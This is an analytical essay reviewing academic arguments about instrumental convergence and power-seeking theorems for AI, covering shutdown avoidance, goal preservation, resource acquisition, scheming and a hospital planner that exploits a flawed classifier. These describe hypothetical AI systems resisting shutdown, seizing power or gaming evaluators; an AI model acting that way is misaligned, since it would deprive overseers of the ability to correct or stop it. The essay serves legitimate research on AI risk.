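In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner claims to be something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments", having written the 2021 and 2022 papers on them. Turner has also written that he regrets the thousands of hours spent on this work and sometimes fantasises about retracting one or both papers. His complaint isn't that the proofs contain an error.

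Turner's criticism of the power-seeking theorems includes the objection to counts that Belrose and Pope made, as well as an objection about reward. The theorems use a reward function to represent what an agent wants. In modern reinforcement learning, Turner argues, reward is mainly a tool for controlling how strongly an update changes the network, and a network can learn from reward without coming to want it. The 2022 paper already included this point in a footnote. If Turner is right, counting reward functions is not a way to count the goals that training might produce, even if developers chose reward functions at random.

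A critic in the comments under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* defended modelling AIs as reward maximisers. The critic argued that people design reinforcement learning methods to increase reward, and that if an AI would be dangerous even when training worked perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe. The critic compared relying on the imperfections to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because our equations leave out some errors.

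This is a good reason to study optimal agents. If we know which reward an AI maximises and can show that maximising it would be disastrous, it is little comfort that the AI may fall slightly short of optimal. But this defence starts from a given reward function, so it gives us no reason to treat all reorderings of that function as equally likely. A forecast based on the theorem would need that assumption.

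Turner's memo doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train as agents. One commenter asked about an AI that reasons at length and trains for a very long time on tasks with measurable outcomes, until it learns to pursue specific results in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", since training for agency might well produce it and the resulting agent might have broad ambitions. But Turner didn't find it obvious that doom would follow by default.

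Commenters pointed out that this exception might cover many systems. One doubted that light training on human feedback still described GPT-4 or Claude 3 well, because their developers were probably also using a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks like coding. Another noted that developers had begun to apply reinforcement learning to models' step-by-step reasoning. Turner's answer about such systems concerns what training for agency tends to produce, so it doesn't restore the theorems as evidence.

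### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections starts from the fact that shutdown is optimal for relatively few reward functions because it is a single state. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a place with many states. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between them but can never leave, and it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

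If Dreamland has ten states in the corridor example and the library, workshop and garden remain, the robot's favourite of the 13 states is in Dreamland in 10/13 of the orderings, or about 77 percent. The table shows how this share changes with the number of states on each side, assuming no two states have the same value.

| Harmless states | Other end states | Orderings that avoid the harmless states |
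|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 1 ("stay on") | 50% |
| 1 (shutdown) | 3 | 75% |
| 1 (shutdown) | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 (Dreamland) | 3 | 23% |

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two ways to respond, and that both have problems. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical fix, which is to give every dangerous AI a large enough Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them all about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If ten harmless states can count as one, we can't learn much from the fact that shutdown was originally counted as one state.

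The reply seems right. An agent that wants paperclips would care whether it was in a workshop with a supply of wire, but not which sheep it was counting. However, this reason depends on what goals are about, and it implies that some ways of assigning values, such as a strong preference for sheep number seven, are much less likely than others. Permutation symmetry therefore fails. A defender who gives this reply is making a different argument for instrumental convergence, one that depends on which goals are realistic.

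The count for *Montezuma's Revenge* has the same weakness. Turner and Tadepalli argue that a player who values final screens will usually leave the first room because far more screens are possible outside it, partly because the score and the player's items can vary more there. Two screens that differ in one digit of the score count as two outcomes. A programmer could reverse the result by adding a dial with enough settings to the first room and making it visible only from there, but few people would expect this to make players stay.

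### Values that could easily have been different

Thorstad also asks why reorderings of an agent's values should matter, since an agent acts on the values it has. If a robot prefers shutdown, learning that it would act differently with its values rearranged doesn't help predict its behaviour. The reorderings would be relevant if a slightly different design or training environment would have given the robot one that made it resist shutdown.

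Thorstad doubts this, and gives the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her. Such people may exist, but it is not just luck that Thorstad isn't one of them. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four possible actions and 24 orderings, 18 of which put a crime first. This is the same share as in the corridor, but it doesn't give Thorstad a 75 percent chance of being a criminal. Adding another hundred crimes would raise the share without making Thorstad any more dangerous.

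The example shows what is wrong with moving from the count to a probability. Whatever produced Thorstad's values, whether genes, upbringing or reflection, didn't assign numbers to actions at random. Training doesn't either, because it adjusts a network in response to what the network does.

Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligent agent whose moral learning and data were far from perfect would still reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The example supports this much less, because it relies on our knowledge of how people usually turn out, and we have no such record for superintelligent machines. We are justified in ignoring the 18 orderings for machines as well as people, but for machines we don't yet have better evidence to use instead.

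Even if we accept the count of reward functions, resisting shutdown is different from seizing power. Thorstad observes that shutdown avoidance is most naturally an answer to people who say we could turn off an AI that was trying to take over, not a reason to think the AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea would seek it too.

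### Drawing a goal that fits the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorem. Because the goals an agent learns are not random draws from all possible rewards, they consider only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end are both compatible with that training.

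The agent then enters a situation unlike anything it met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. The proof has four steps:

1. Training never visited any of the states that the agent can now reach, so swapping their rewards changes nothing about its behaviour in training. The new reward function is still in the compatible set.
2. Suppose some compatible goal makes shutdown optimal. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could return to again and again.
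3. The agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly after the swap, so if it is patient enough, it no longer shuts down.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine such states, for example, the share is at least 90 percent. Whether a state meets the patience condition depends on how far away it is. If γ is 0.9, a state that the agent reaches on step 10 and never leaves is worth about 3.9 immediate visits, so it counts towards n. If the agent takes 30 steps to reach the state, it is worth only about half a visit and doesn't count, but at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 75 visits and does.

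Shutdown is worth less here than in the corridor, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. The proof also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose every state instead gave a reward between −2 and −1, and γ were 0.9. Carrying on forever would total at most −9 and shutting down at least −1.8, so the agent would shut down however we rearranged the rewards. In the 2021 theorem, by contrast, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown reward forever, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its choice.

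Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is "uniformly drawn from the training-compatible goal set", which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. They call this a simplification and would like future work to relax it. No uniform distribution exists over rewards that can be any number from zero upwards, but the argument would work with permutation symmetry alone, provided that the symmetry holds for the states that training never visited.

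Krakovna and Kramar still assume that once an agent has fitted its training rewards, its training has no influence on how it values new states. Belrose and Pope attacked this assumption with their overfitting parody, in which a network's answers to new questions are arbitrary once it has fitted the training examples. Krakovna and Kramar have answered the complaint that the 2021 theorem counts goals that training would rule out, but they have not shown that training picks evenly among the goals that remain. Carlsmith found the same gap in the strict counting argument for scheming.

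The paper's own example is evidence against an even draw. When experimenters moved the coin, the CoinRun agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Most ways of assigning rewards to unfamiliar states would not lead it there. Turner made a similar point in an online exchange about the paper, using a simulated mouse whose cheese had always been in the five-by-five top-right corner of its maze during training. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner and to look for cheese once it was near. If the mouse's favourite square in a new 225-square maze were an even draw, that square would be in the corner only one time in nine.

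Krakovna replied that the compatible set was meant to predict only an agent's tendency to seek power in a new situation, not everything it would do. She suggested that an agent driven by things that correlated with reward in training would probably have the same tendency, because power is useful for so many of those things. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but thought the assumptions unlikely.

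The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. A mouse that wants to reach the cheese or the corner has reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach either once it is off. We can see this without drawing its goal from a set. If we rely on the draw, we would need to explain why we should trust a method to predict whether the mouse will let us turn it off when that method fails to predict where the mouse goes.

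The proof is also less useful when training includes shutdown. If the agent has often shut down on request, training has visited the shutdown state, so swapping that state's reward may contradict the agent's past behaviour. Developers could still worry that an agent would treat a real shutdown differently from a practice one, but predicting this would require evidence about how agents generalise from training.

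### What survives of the theorems

None of these objections makes the 2021 theorem false. Turner and colleagues proved what it states about reorderings. They were writing partly in response to researchers who suspected that fears about power-seeking come from imagining machines as people, and the theorem is a good answer to that suspicion. The robot in the corridor has no fear of death, but it avoids shutdown whenever it prefers the library. A single ordering is enough to show this, so the answer doesn't depend on the count.

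A forecast depends on this count and, as with schemers, on how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose nine compatible goals avoid shutdown for every one that favours shutdown, but training is 100 times more likely to produce any particular goal that favours shutdown. The odds of avoidance are then 9/100, a probability of about 8 percent. The theorems provide the nine-to-one ratio but no information about the factor of 100, which could just as well be 1 or 1/100.

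Extra assumptions could fill this gap, but Tarsney warns that results relying on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment provide only limited support for the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

An older theorem, from 2015, doesn't rely on counting. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that tries to maximise the total value of all of them. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region and can profitably move that region's resources elsewhere, every optimal plan uses them. If the agent cares a little about the region, it will still take the resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Neither result relies on claims about "most" agents or on reorderings, so the objections to counting don't apply.

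Thorstad replies that this is plausible but not very surprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. The theorem leaves open how much weight an AI will give to the region we live in, and Thorstad points out that designers would naturally try to make that weight large. Anyone who expects them to fail needs a reason, and if the reason is that most possible weights are small, the argument relies on counting again.

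*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a claim about training that could serve as such a reason. It separates the claim that many goals encourage power-seeking from the claim that training would reinforce such goals. It proposes that a schemer's good behaviour would earn high reward, which would strengthen the goals behind that behaviour. This assumes that the AI is already a schemer. But the claim is about which goals training strengthens, so evidence for or against it has to come from training.

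## What agents with unknown goals have reason to do

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that the thesis does not depend on which goals training produces. They start from a goal, wherever it came from, and use decision theory to work out which means would serve it. More computers would help a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, even if nobody is likely to build one. Someone can therefore refuse to infer probabilities from counts of goals and still accept every claim of the form "an agent with this goal would have reason to do that".

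The reply is right about any single goal, but people use the thesis to make predictions when they don't know the goal. Suppose hikers are setting out into a valley with several villages. A free map helps a hiker reach any of them, so we can predict that hikers will take one even if we don't know how many are heading for each village. We do need to know that to predict which way they will turn at a fork. The objections to counting arguments therefore apply to the thesis if seeking power is like choosing a turn at the fork, but not if it is like taking the map.

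### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He thinks it is fair to object that training Sia for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task. But he grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are drawn at random, and asks what Sia would then probably do.

A function D represents Sia's desires by giving each possible history of the world a number, which is higher the better that history satisfies Sia. A history covers the whole of time, including everything Sia does. The random draw meets three conditions:

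- Every history has the same expected value, μ.
- A history is as likely to be worth μ + x as μ − x, for any x.
- Learning what some histories are worth to Sia tells us nothing about what others are worth.

Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each history that was above μ is below it by the same amount, and the mirror image reverses Sia's preference. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer dying as living.

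The mirror argument does not show that options are equally likely when there are more than two of them, or when Sia will have further choices later. In those cases Gallow finds three biases. Sia is biased toward an option if the probability of choosing it is above 1/n, where n is the number of options, so Sia may still be unlikely to choose it.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance, if the values of all histories follow the same bell curve. A gamble's expected value is an average over several histories, and averages vary less than single values, so a gamble is less likely to be the best option. Suppose one option leads to a known history, and two others each lead to one of two histories with equal probability. The certain option is best about 37 percent of the time, and each gamble about 32 percent. Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias favours resources or technology.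 The bias may even count against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't easily predict what it will do once it is cleverer.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose the first prize. Changing its desires leads to one possible history, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two others. If the values it assigns to these three histories follow the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Both could be right, since an agent can be likely to do something that rationality doesn't require.

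The third bias is towards options that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 90 percent.

This does not always favour staying alive, even though a dead agent makes no more choices. Gallow gives the example of a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game stops after ten rounds. Sia then has 11 possible plans, one for each round in which it might take the safe option and one for never taking it. Ten of the 11 begin with Russian roulette. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan and then sticks to it, the probability that it plays Russian roulette in the first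 round is about 91 percent.

The example shows that a bias towards having choices is different from a bias towards survival, but not that the two usually conflict. It leaves out all the choices Sia would have after leaving the game alive, and including them could easily reverse the result. Gallow concludes that whether Sia tries to stay alive depends heavily on the details of the decision.

### First moves and whole plans

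A commenter on a draft that Gallow posted online in 2023 objected that the equal-odds result compares two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about first moves. One plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another might begin by improving technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan over the other. But nearly all the plans that are best for some set of desires could still begin by improving technology.

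The logic is right, as the ten prizes illustrate. Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the second as the second to the first, yet it nearly always waits. Whether better technology has the same advantage depends on how we sample Sia's desires, as an invented example shows.

Suppose Sia has ten moves to slide a pointer along a ruler. An ordinary move shifts the pointer 1 cm left or right. Sia can instead use its first move to get a motor, which makes each of the other nine moves shift the pointer 20 cm. Without the motor, Sia can finish at any of 11 positions within 10 cm of the start. With it, Sia can finish at any of ten positions between 20 and 180 cm away. The table gives the chance that getting the motor is best under three ways of drawing Sia's desires.

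| What Sia values | Chance that the motor is best |
|---|---|
| Every route separately, with independent values | 33% |
| Only the final position, with independent values | 48% |
| Finishing close to a favourite point, which is equally likely to be anywhere within 180 cm | 92% |

The three rows show different ways of choosing a goal "at random". In the first, each of the three possible first moves begins 512 routes, so the motor has no advantage. In the second, the motor gives access to ten of the 21 positions. In the third, the motor is better whenever the favourite point is more than 15 cm from the start.

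Other commenters rejected the assumption that the values of different histories are independent, because we would expect an agent to value similar histories similarly. This matters in the ruler example, where the motor's reach is a great help only if nearby positions are worth similar amounts. One of them considered any talk of "most goals" arbitrary and argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how likely actual training is to produce them.

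Gallow replied that he had tried to be charitable to the thesis by choosing the most natural distribution, and asked critics which one they would use instead. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the technology example, since plans that open up more choices are more numerous but also less predictable. His request for a distribution is fair, because anyone who says that an agent with unknown goals will "probably" improve its technology needs one. In the ruler example, the choice of distribution moves the answer from 33 to 92 percent.

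### Which assumption does the work?

Tarsney looks for results that hold for many distributions. In his framework, an agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes, each with a utility from 0 to 1. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries, one for each strategy it could follow from there. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

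A "random agent" picks whatever gives it the highest expected utility and settles ties at random. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

- **Symmetric:** it has permutation symmetry, so it favours no outcome over another.
- **Regular:** every region of the space of utility functions that has some volume also has some probability, so the distribution rules out no kind of goal in advance.
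- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He calls a kind of power weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two options, is at least as likely to take the one with more of it as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take that option than the other, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

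Suppose a machine runs a greenhouse that will end up full of roses, tulips or lilies. It must first sign a contract with one of two suppliers, Ash or Birch, and its goals concern only which flowers it ends up with.

**Proposition 1.** Ash sells only roses, while Birch sells roses and tulips, so no machine can do worse by signing with Birch. Let p be the probability that the machine prefers tulips to roses. If it does, it signs with Birch, and otherwise it is equally likely to sign with either. It therefore signs with Birch with probability p + (1 − p)/2. This is at least a half for any p, so weak convergence needs none of the three properties. Strict convergence needs p to be above zero, which regularity guarantees. In the general proof, some utility function ranks one of the extra lotteries above everything in the smaller set. Functions close enough to it do the same, and together they fill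 a region of positive volume, which has positive probability under regularity.

The proof of Proposition 1 does not depend on different goals being equally likely. If the machine were equally likely to prefer roses or tulips, it would choose Birch 75 percent of the time. If developers made a preference for tulips very rare, with p at 2 percent, the figure would fall to 51 percent, but it would not drop below half.

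**Proposition 2.** Now Ash supplies each flower with probability one third. Birch lets the machine pick a flower, then supplies that flower with probability one half and each of the other two with probability one quarter. If the average value of the three flowers is m and the machine's favourite is worth b, Ash is worth m and Birch is worth (3m + b)/4, so Birch is better whenever b is greater than m. This holds unless the machine values all three flowers equally, so every machine with any preference among them signs with Birch. Training that changes which flower such a machine prefers doesn't change its choice of supplier.

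The machine would even take a risk to sign with Birch, but how much risk depends on its goal. Suppose a failed attempt would leave it with its least favourite flower. A machine that wants only one kind of flower would accept up to a 33 percent chance of failure, while one that dislikes one kind and likes the other two equally would accept only up to 11 percent.

**Proposition 3.** Finally, Ash sells only roses, and Birch sells tulips and lilies, so neither supplier offers everything the other does. But if we swap the names of roses and tulips, Ash's range becomes part of Birch's. Tarsney's third definition of power therefore ranks Birch higher, on the principle that an agent's power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. Given symmetry, roses are the favourite one time in three, so the machine signs with Birch two times in three. As with the robot that developers trained to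 accept being turned off, this figure would be wrong if training usually made roses the favourite.

The proof of Proposition 3 depends on symmetry, which makes a random agent as likely to find its best lottery in one set as in a relabelled copy of that set. This is the principle of indifference applied to outcomes, and a forecast based on the 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues needs the same assumption. Even with this assumption, the result is only weak. In Tarsney's counterexample, adapted to the greenhouse, Ash offers roses, tulips and lilies with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Birch offers a choice of two lotteries over the same flowers, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Birch offers more choice, but compared with Ash's lottery, both of its lotteries only shift probability from roses to tulips. The machine therefore signs with Birch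 if it prefers tulips to roses, which is true half the time.

Tarsney's Proposition 4 strengthens Proposition 3 by requiring that, after the relabelling, the stronger option make it possible to improve on every lottery the other option offers.

| Proposition | What the stronger option offers | What the proof needs | Chance that a random agent takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything the other does, and more | Regularity | Above 50% |
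| 2 | Room to improve on everything the other does | Non-uniformity | 100% |
| 3 | As in 1, but after relabelling outcomes | Symmetry | At least 50% |
| 4 | As in 2, but after relabelling outcomes | Symmetry and regularity | Above 50% |

In the 2021 debate under the post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a defender of the classic argument asked why it matters that an AI's goal won't be a random draw from all possible goals. Propositions 1 and 2 show that it doesn't matter when one option is at least as good for every goal. We can then predict the direction of an agent's choice without counting goals, so the indifference objection doesn't apply. When each option is better for some goals, as in Proposition 3, the prediction depends on how likely those goals are, and the objection is as strong as it is against the counting argument for scheming.

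### Is survival like a free map?

Tarsney argues that, with some idealisation, Propositions 1 and 2 cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can only do nothing, which a living agent can also do, so survival offers every option death does and usually more. Free information never takes away an option, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power might improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants, though Tarsney considers this a bigger idealisation.

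Gallow found no general bias towards survival, and the two models differ because they define outcomes differently. In Gallow's model, a history in which Sia lives and does nothing is different from one in which it dies, and Sia may prefer either. No history is possible under both options, so neither option can include all the histories the other offers, and Propositions 1 and 2 never apply. Gallow calls these "grand-world" decisions and argues that real agents face them. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take over the world.

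Tarsney's model fits an agent that cares only about outcomes, such as the final number of paperclips. Gallow's allows for an agent that also cares how outcomes come about. An AI that cared about staying within its instructions would not treat a stolen computer as equivalent to one its owners had given it. So even the arguments that don't count goals depend on an assumption about the agent's goals, namely that it is nearly indifferent to how it achieves them.

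Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences should consider an aversion to seeking power no more likely than an attraction to it. This argument relies again on the principle of indifference. But developers have obvious reasons to train an AI to avoid seizing power and few reasons to train it to enjoy doing so, although they may not succeed.

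Another difficulty is that acquiring real power takes time, involves risk and closes off other options. Gallow points out that cost-free power is useful in the same sense as cost-free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will carry birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that real choices rarely if ever fit Propositions 1 and 2 exactly, but compares the propositions to the theorem that free information is never harmful, which is useful even though information is almost never free. That is a good defence when the agent has to give up very little for power. When it has to give up more, we need to know how much it would be willing to give up, and the greenhouse machines' limits of 33 and 11 percent show that this depends on what it wants.

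### Options that power cannot rank

A single score for power that ranks every option would not avoid these problems. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking can predict a random agent's choices in this way, even if we assume symmetry.

His proof works as follows with three flowers. Ash lets the machine rule out one flower and gives it an even chance of each of the others. Birch lets it pick one flower and gives it a 60 percent chance of that flower and a 20 percent chance of each of the others. A machine that is easy to please values two flowers at 1 and the third at 0. It prefers Ash, which is worth 1 to it, to Birch, which is worth 0.8. A machine that is hard to please values one flower at 1 and the others at 0. It prefers Birch, which is worth 0.6 to it, to Ash, which is worth 0.5.

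Symmetry can't settle the matter, because treating the three flowers alike doesn't determine how many machines are easy to please. A distribution can have all three of Tarsney's properties whether almost all of its machines are easy to please or almost none are. If we also assume that each flower's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of machines choose Ash, but that result depends on the added assumption.

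Tarsney makes an important exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and power that falls slightly short of absolute is almost as good. Suppose a third supplier, Cedar, has a 98 percent chance of delivering the flower the machine chooses and a 1 percent chance of delivering each of the others. Every machine that has any preference among the flowers prefers Cedar to Birch. A machine prefers Ash to Cedar only if it likes its second favourite almost as much as its favourite, and even then it gains very little from choosing Ash. With the even draw, about 98 percent of machines choose Cedar.

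So the thesis is most useful for predicting how an AI will behave if it has a good chance of gaining almost complete control. Even such an AI might not seek power if it expected to do very well without it, or if it would have to give up a lot to try. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little use for prediction. He also doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have anything close to random goals, and allows that their goals may predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

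One agent's power need not come at another's expense, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each go along with whatever another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings, at nobody's expense. Agents are more likely to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, but it is a further premise that they are like this. Thorstad argued in June 2026 that none of the leading defences establishes instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI will disempower humanity.

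### Extreme resources, compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines the claim that acquiring extreme resources would "promote" almost any goal, and concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. The natural reading of "promote" is "make success more likely", which requires an alternative to compare with. That alternative can't always be doing nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to achieve a goal. For example, a job applicant who is certain to get the job unless they pester the employer promotes their goal by keeping quiet.

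Trying to acquire extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is alarming only if those are an AI's only two options. An AI that tried to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but doing so doesn't promote every goal. Sharadin gives the example of buying a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, which is no more likely to succeed with a million dollars than with one. Even a machine that could always use more resources, such as one calculating digits of pi, might do better to pursue a moderate amount, because trying to get an extreme amount is harder and can fail more disastrously.

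Sharadin also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal describes. If a millionaire's goal is to buy gum, gaining one more dollar doesn't make the world more like one in which he has bought it. This account therefore gives even less support to the idea that almost every goal calls for extreme resources.

The gum example is a little too convenient, because an agent that cared only about getting the gum might want extra resources to guard against unlikely accidents. But collecting them takes time, and the goal is to buy gum now. To predict whether an AI would seek moderate or extreme resources, we therefore need to know how likely it is to have an open-ended goal and what it would risk by pursuing more. If an AI could take vast resources quickly and safely, Sharadin's point about the dangers of trying would be much weaker for open-ended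 goals.

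## Whether AI systems have goals that can vary freely

Tarsney's greenhouse machine signs with the more flexible supplier because it works out that this contract is more likely to get it the flowers it wants. A machine that signs out of habit might choose the other supplier, even if people say it wants tulips because it usually ends up growing them. The arguments about power so far rest on the assumption that machines choose means because those means serve a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce such machines, and this doubt could matter even for arguments that don't count goals.

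### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. They reject goal realism, on which goals explain behaviour. For example, a realist would say that a robot collects coins because it wants them, while a reductionist would say that it turns at one kind of corner and jumps at one kind of gap, and that "it wants coins" is a convenient summary.

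They need the distinction because of Huemer's rule about explanatory variables. If goals explain behaviour, the rule would let someone assign equal probabilities to different goals, as the argument for scheming does, but not to a network's different outputs, as the overfitting parody does, so the parody would no longer discredit the argument. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback that anyone who rejects the principle of indifference entirely can ignore.

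Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour is more basic than goals because an agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. That seems true, but goals can still be causes. A thermostat's setting can't change without changing what the thermostat would do at some temperature, yet the setting explains why the heating comes on. Belrose and Pope concede in a footnote that a reductionist might identify goals with brain states rather than with patterns of behaviour.

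### The cost of a goal slot

A thermostat's dial is a simple example of what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot". If an AI had one, changing the slot's contents would redirect all the AI's planning ability towards the new goal. Carlsmith contrasts such "clean" goal-directedness with a "messy" kind, which emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires. He suspects humans are somewhere in between.

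Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce a goal slot, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than building it from reusable parts. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full "[separation between goal and goal-achieving engine]" is expensive. The bracketed words are Belrose and Pope's. Millidge wrote "full orthogonality" in his essay, *Orthogonality is expensive*, both there and in a later sentence where they substitute "[separation]".

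Millidge distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality, so the passage is not the attack on the orthogonality thesis that its original wording suggests. Orthogonality in design means that somebody could build an AI to pursue any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, and Millidge calls only this kind "expensive". The distinction was first made in a footnote. When a commenter objected that orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis, Millidge agreed to move the distinction into the main text and find a better name for the runtime property. Belrose and Pope's substitution therefore reflects Millidge's meaning fairly well.

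Two delivery drivers illustrate the argument about computation. One has a map and can plan a route to any address. The other has memorised the way from the depot to the hospital, which takes less thought on each trip but doesn't help with getting to the school. Similarly, developers often train a network to go straight from a situation to an action, instead of building a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and then ranks them. This takes much less computation, but what the network has learned may be useless for a different reward. Millidge concludes that systems will fall at various points between full flexibility and full specialisation, depending on their constraints.

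This is a good argument against expecting an AI to have a slot that accepts any goal. But an AI can be dangerous even if its goal can't be swapped for another. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave the example of a chess robot that ignores the grain of the wooden board, because its only goal is to win, and still invents new strategies. Others have pointed out that an agent can pursue goals without an explicit place for them, and *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives humans as an example.

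Carlsmith expects an AI with human-level ability at many tasks to need flexible planning abilities that it can redirect to new tasks, much as people can often do a decent job of something they have never tried before. Language models already have some of this flexibility, since the same model can write advertisements for two rival shops. A commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that such models can pursue any goal that people might plausibly have. But the user sets these goals in the prompt, so they are little evidence of what the model would pursue if nobody asked it to do anything.

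### The hospital planner

Even an AI with an explicit internal objective might not behave as though it had that goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

Suppose the language model proposes ordinary surgery 90 percent of the time, surgery with extra checks 9.9 percent, and, 0.1 percent of the time, a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Suppose the classifier also gives ordinary surgery the highest estimate and endless cleaning the lowest. The table uses these invented numbers to show how often the system picks each plan.

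| Plans proposed (N) | Ordinary surgery | Extra checks | Endless cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

The system looks like a careful surgeon when it searches ten plans, but it exploits a flaw in the classifier when it searches 10,000. Belrose and Pope argue that it still wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The classifier was trained on past plans, so words about checking and cleaning would lower its estimate more than words about blackmail. More search therefore makes the plans sillier without making them more cunning.

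The example depends on a classifier that judges plans by how they look. If the system instead had an accurate model of what would happen at the hospital, more search would tend to find plans that actually prevent lawsuits, and blackmail might be one of them. Training on real outcomes puts some pressure on a system to develop such a model, since plans that only look good will fail. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that real systems would not search this crudely, though they expect the same basic dynamics. They have shown that an inner objective isn't enough to produce the corresponding behaviour, but capable systems might still pursue their objectives in clever ways.

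### Fodor's frog

Belrose and Pope also argue that goal realism leads to absurd conclusions about evolution. Where frogs live, small black dots in the air are usually flies. A frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots will therefore snap at the same things and catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection.

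Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that Fodor was wrong to assume that a frog has a precise inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They think training likewise only has to produce AI systems that behave well in likely situations, and that such systems will have the right goals for all practical purposes.

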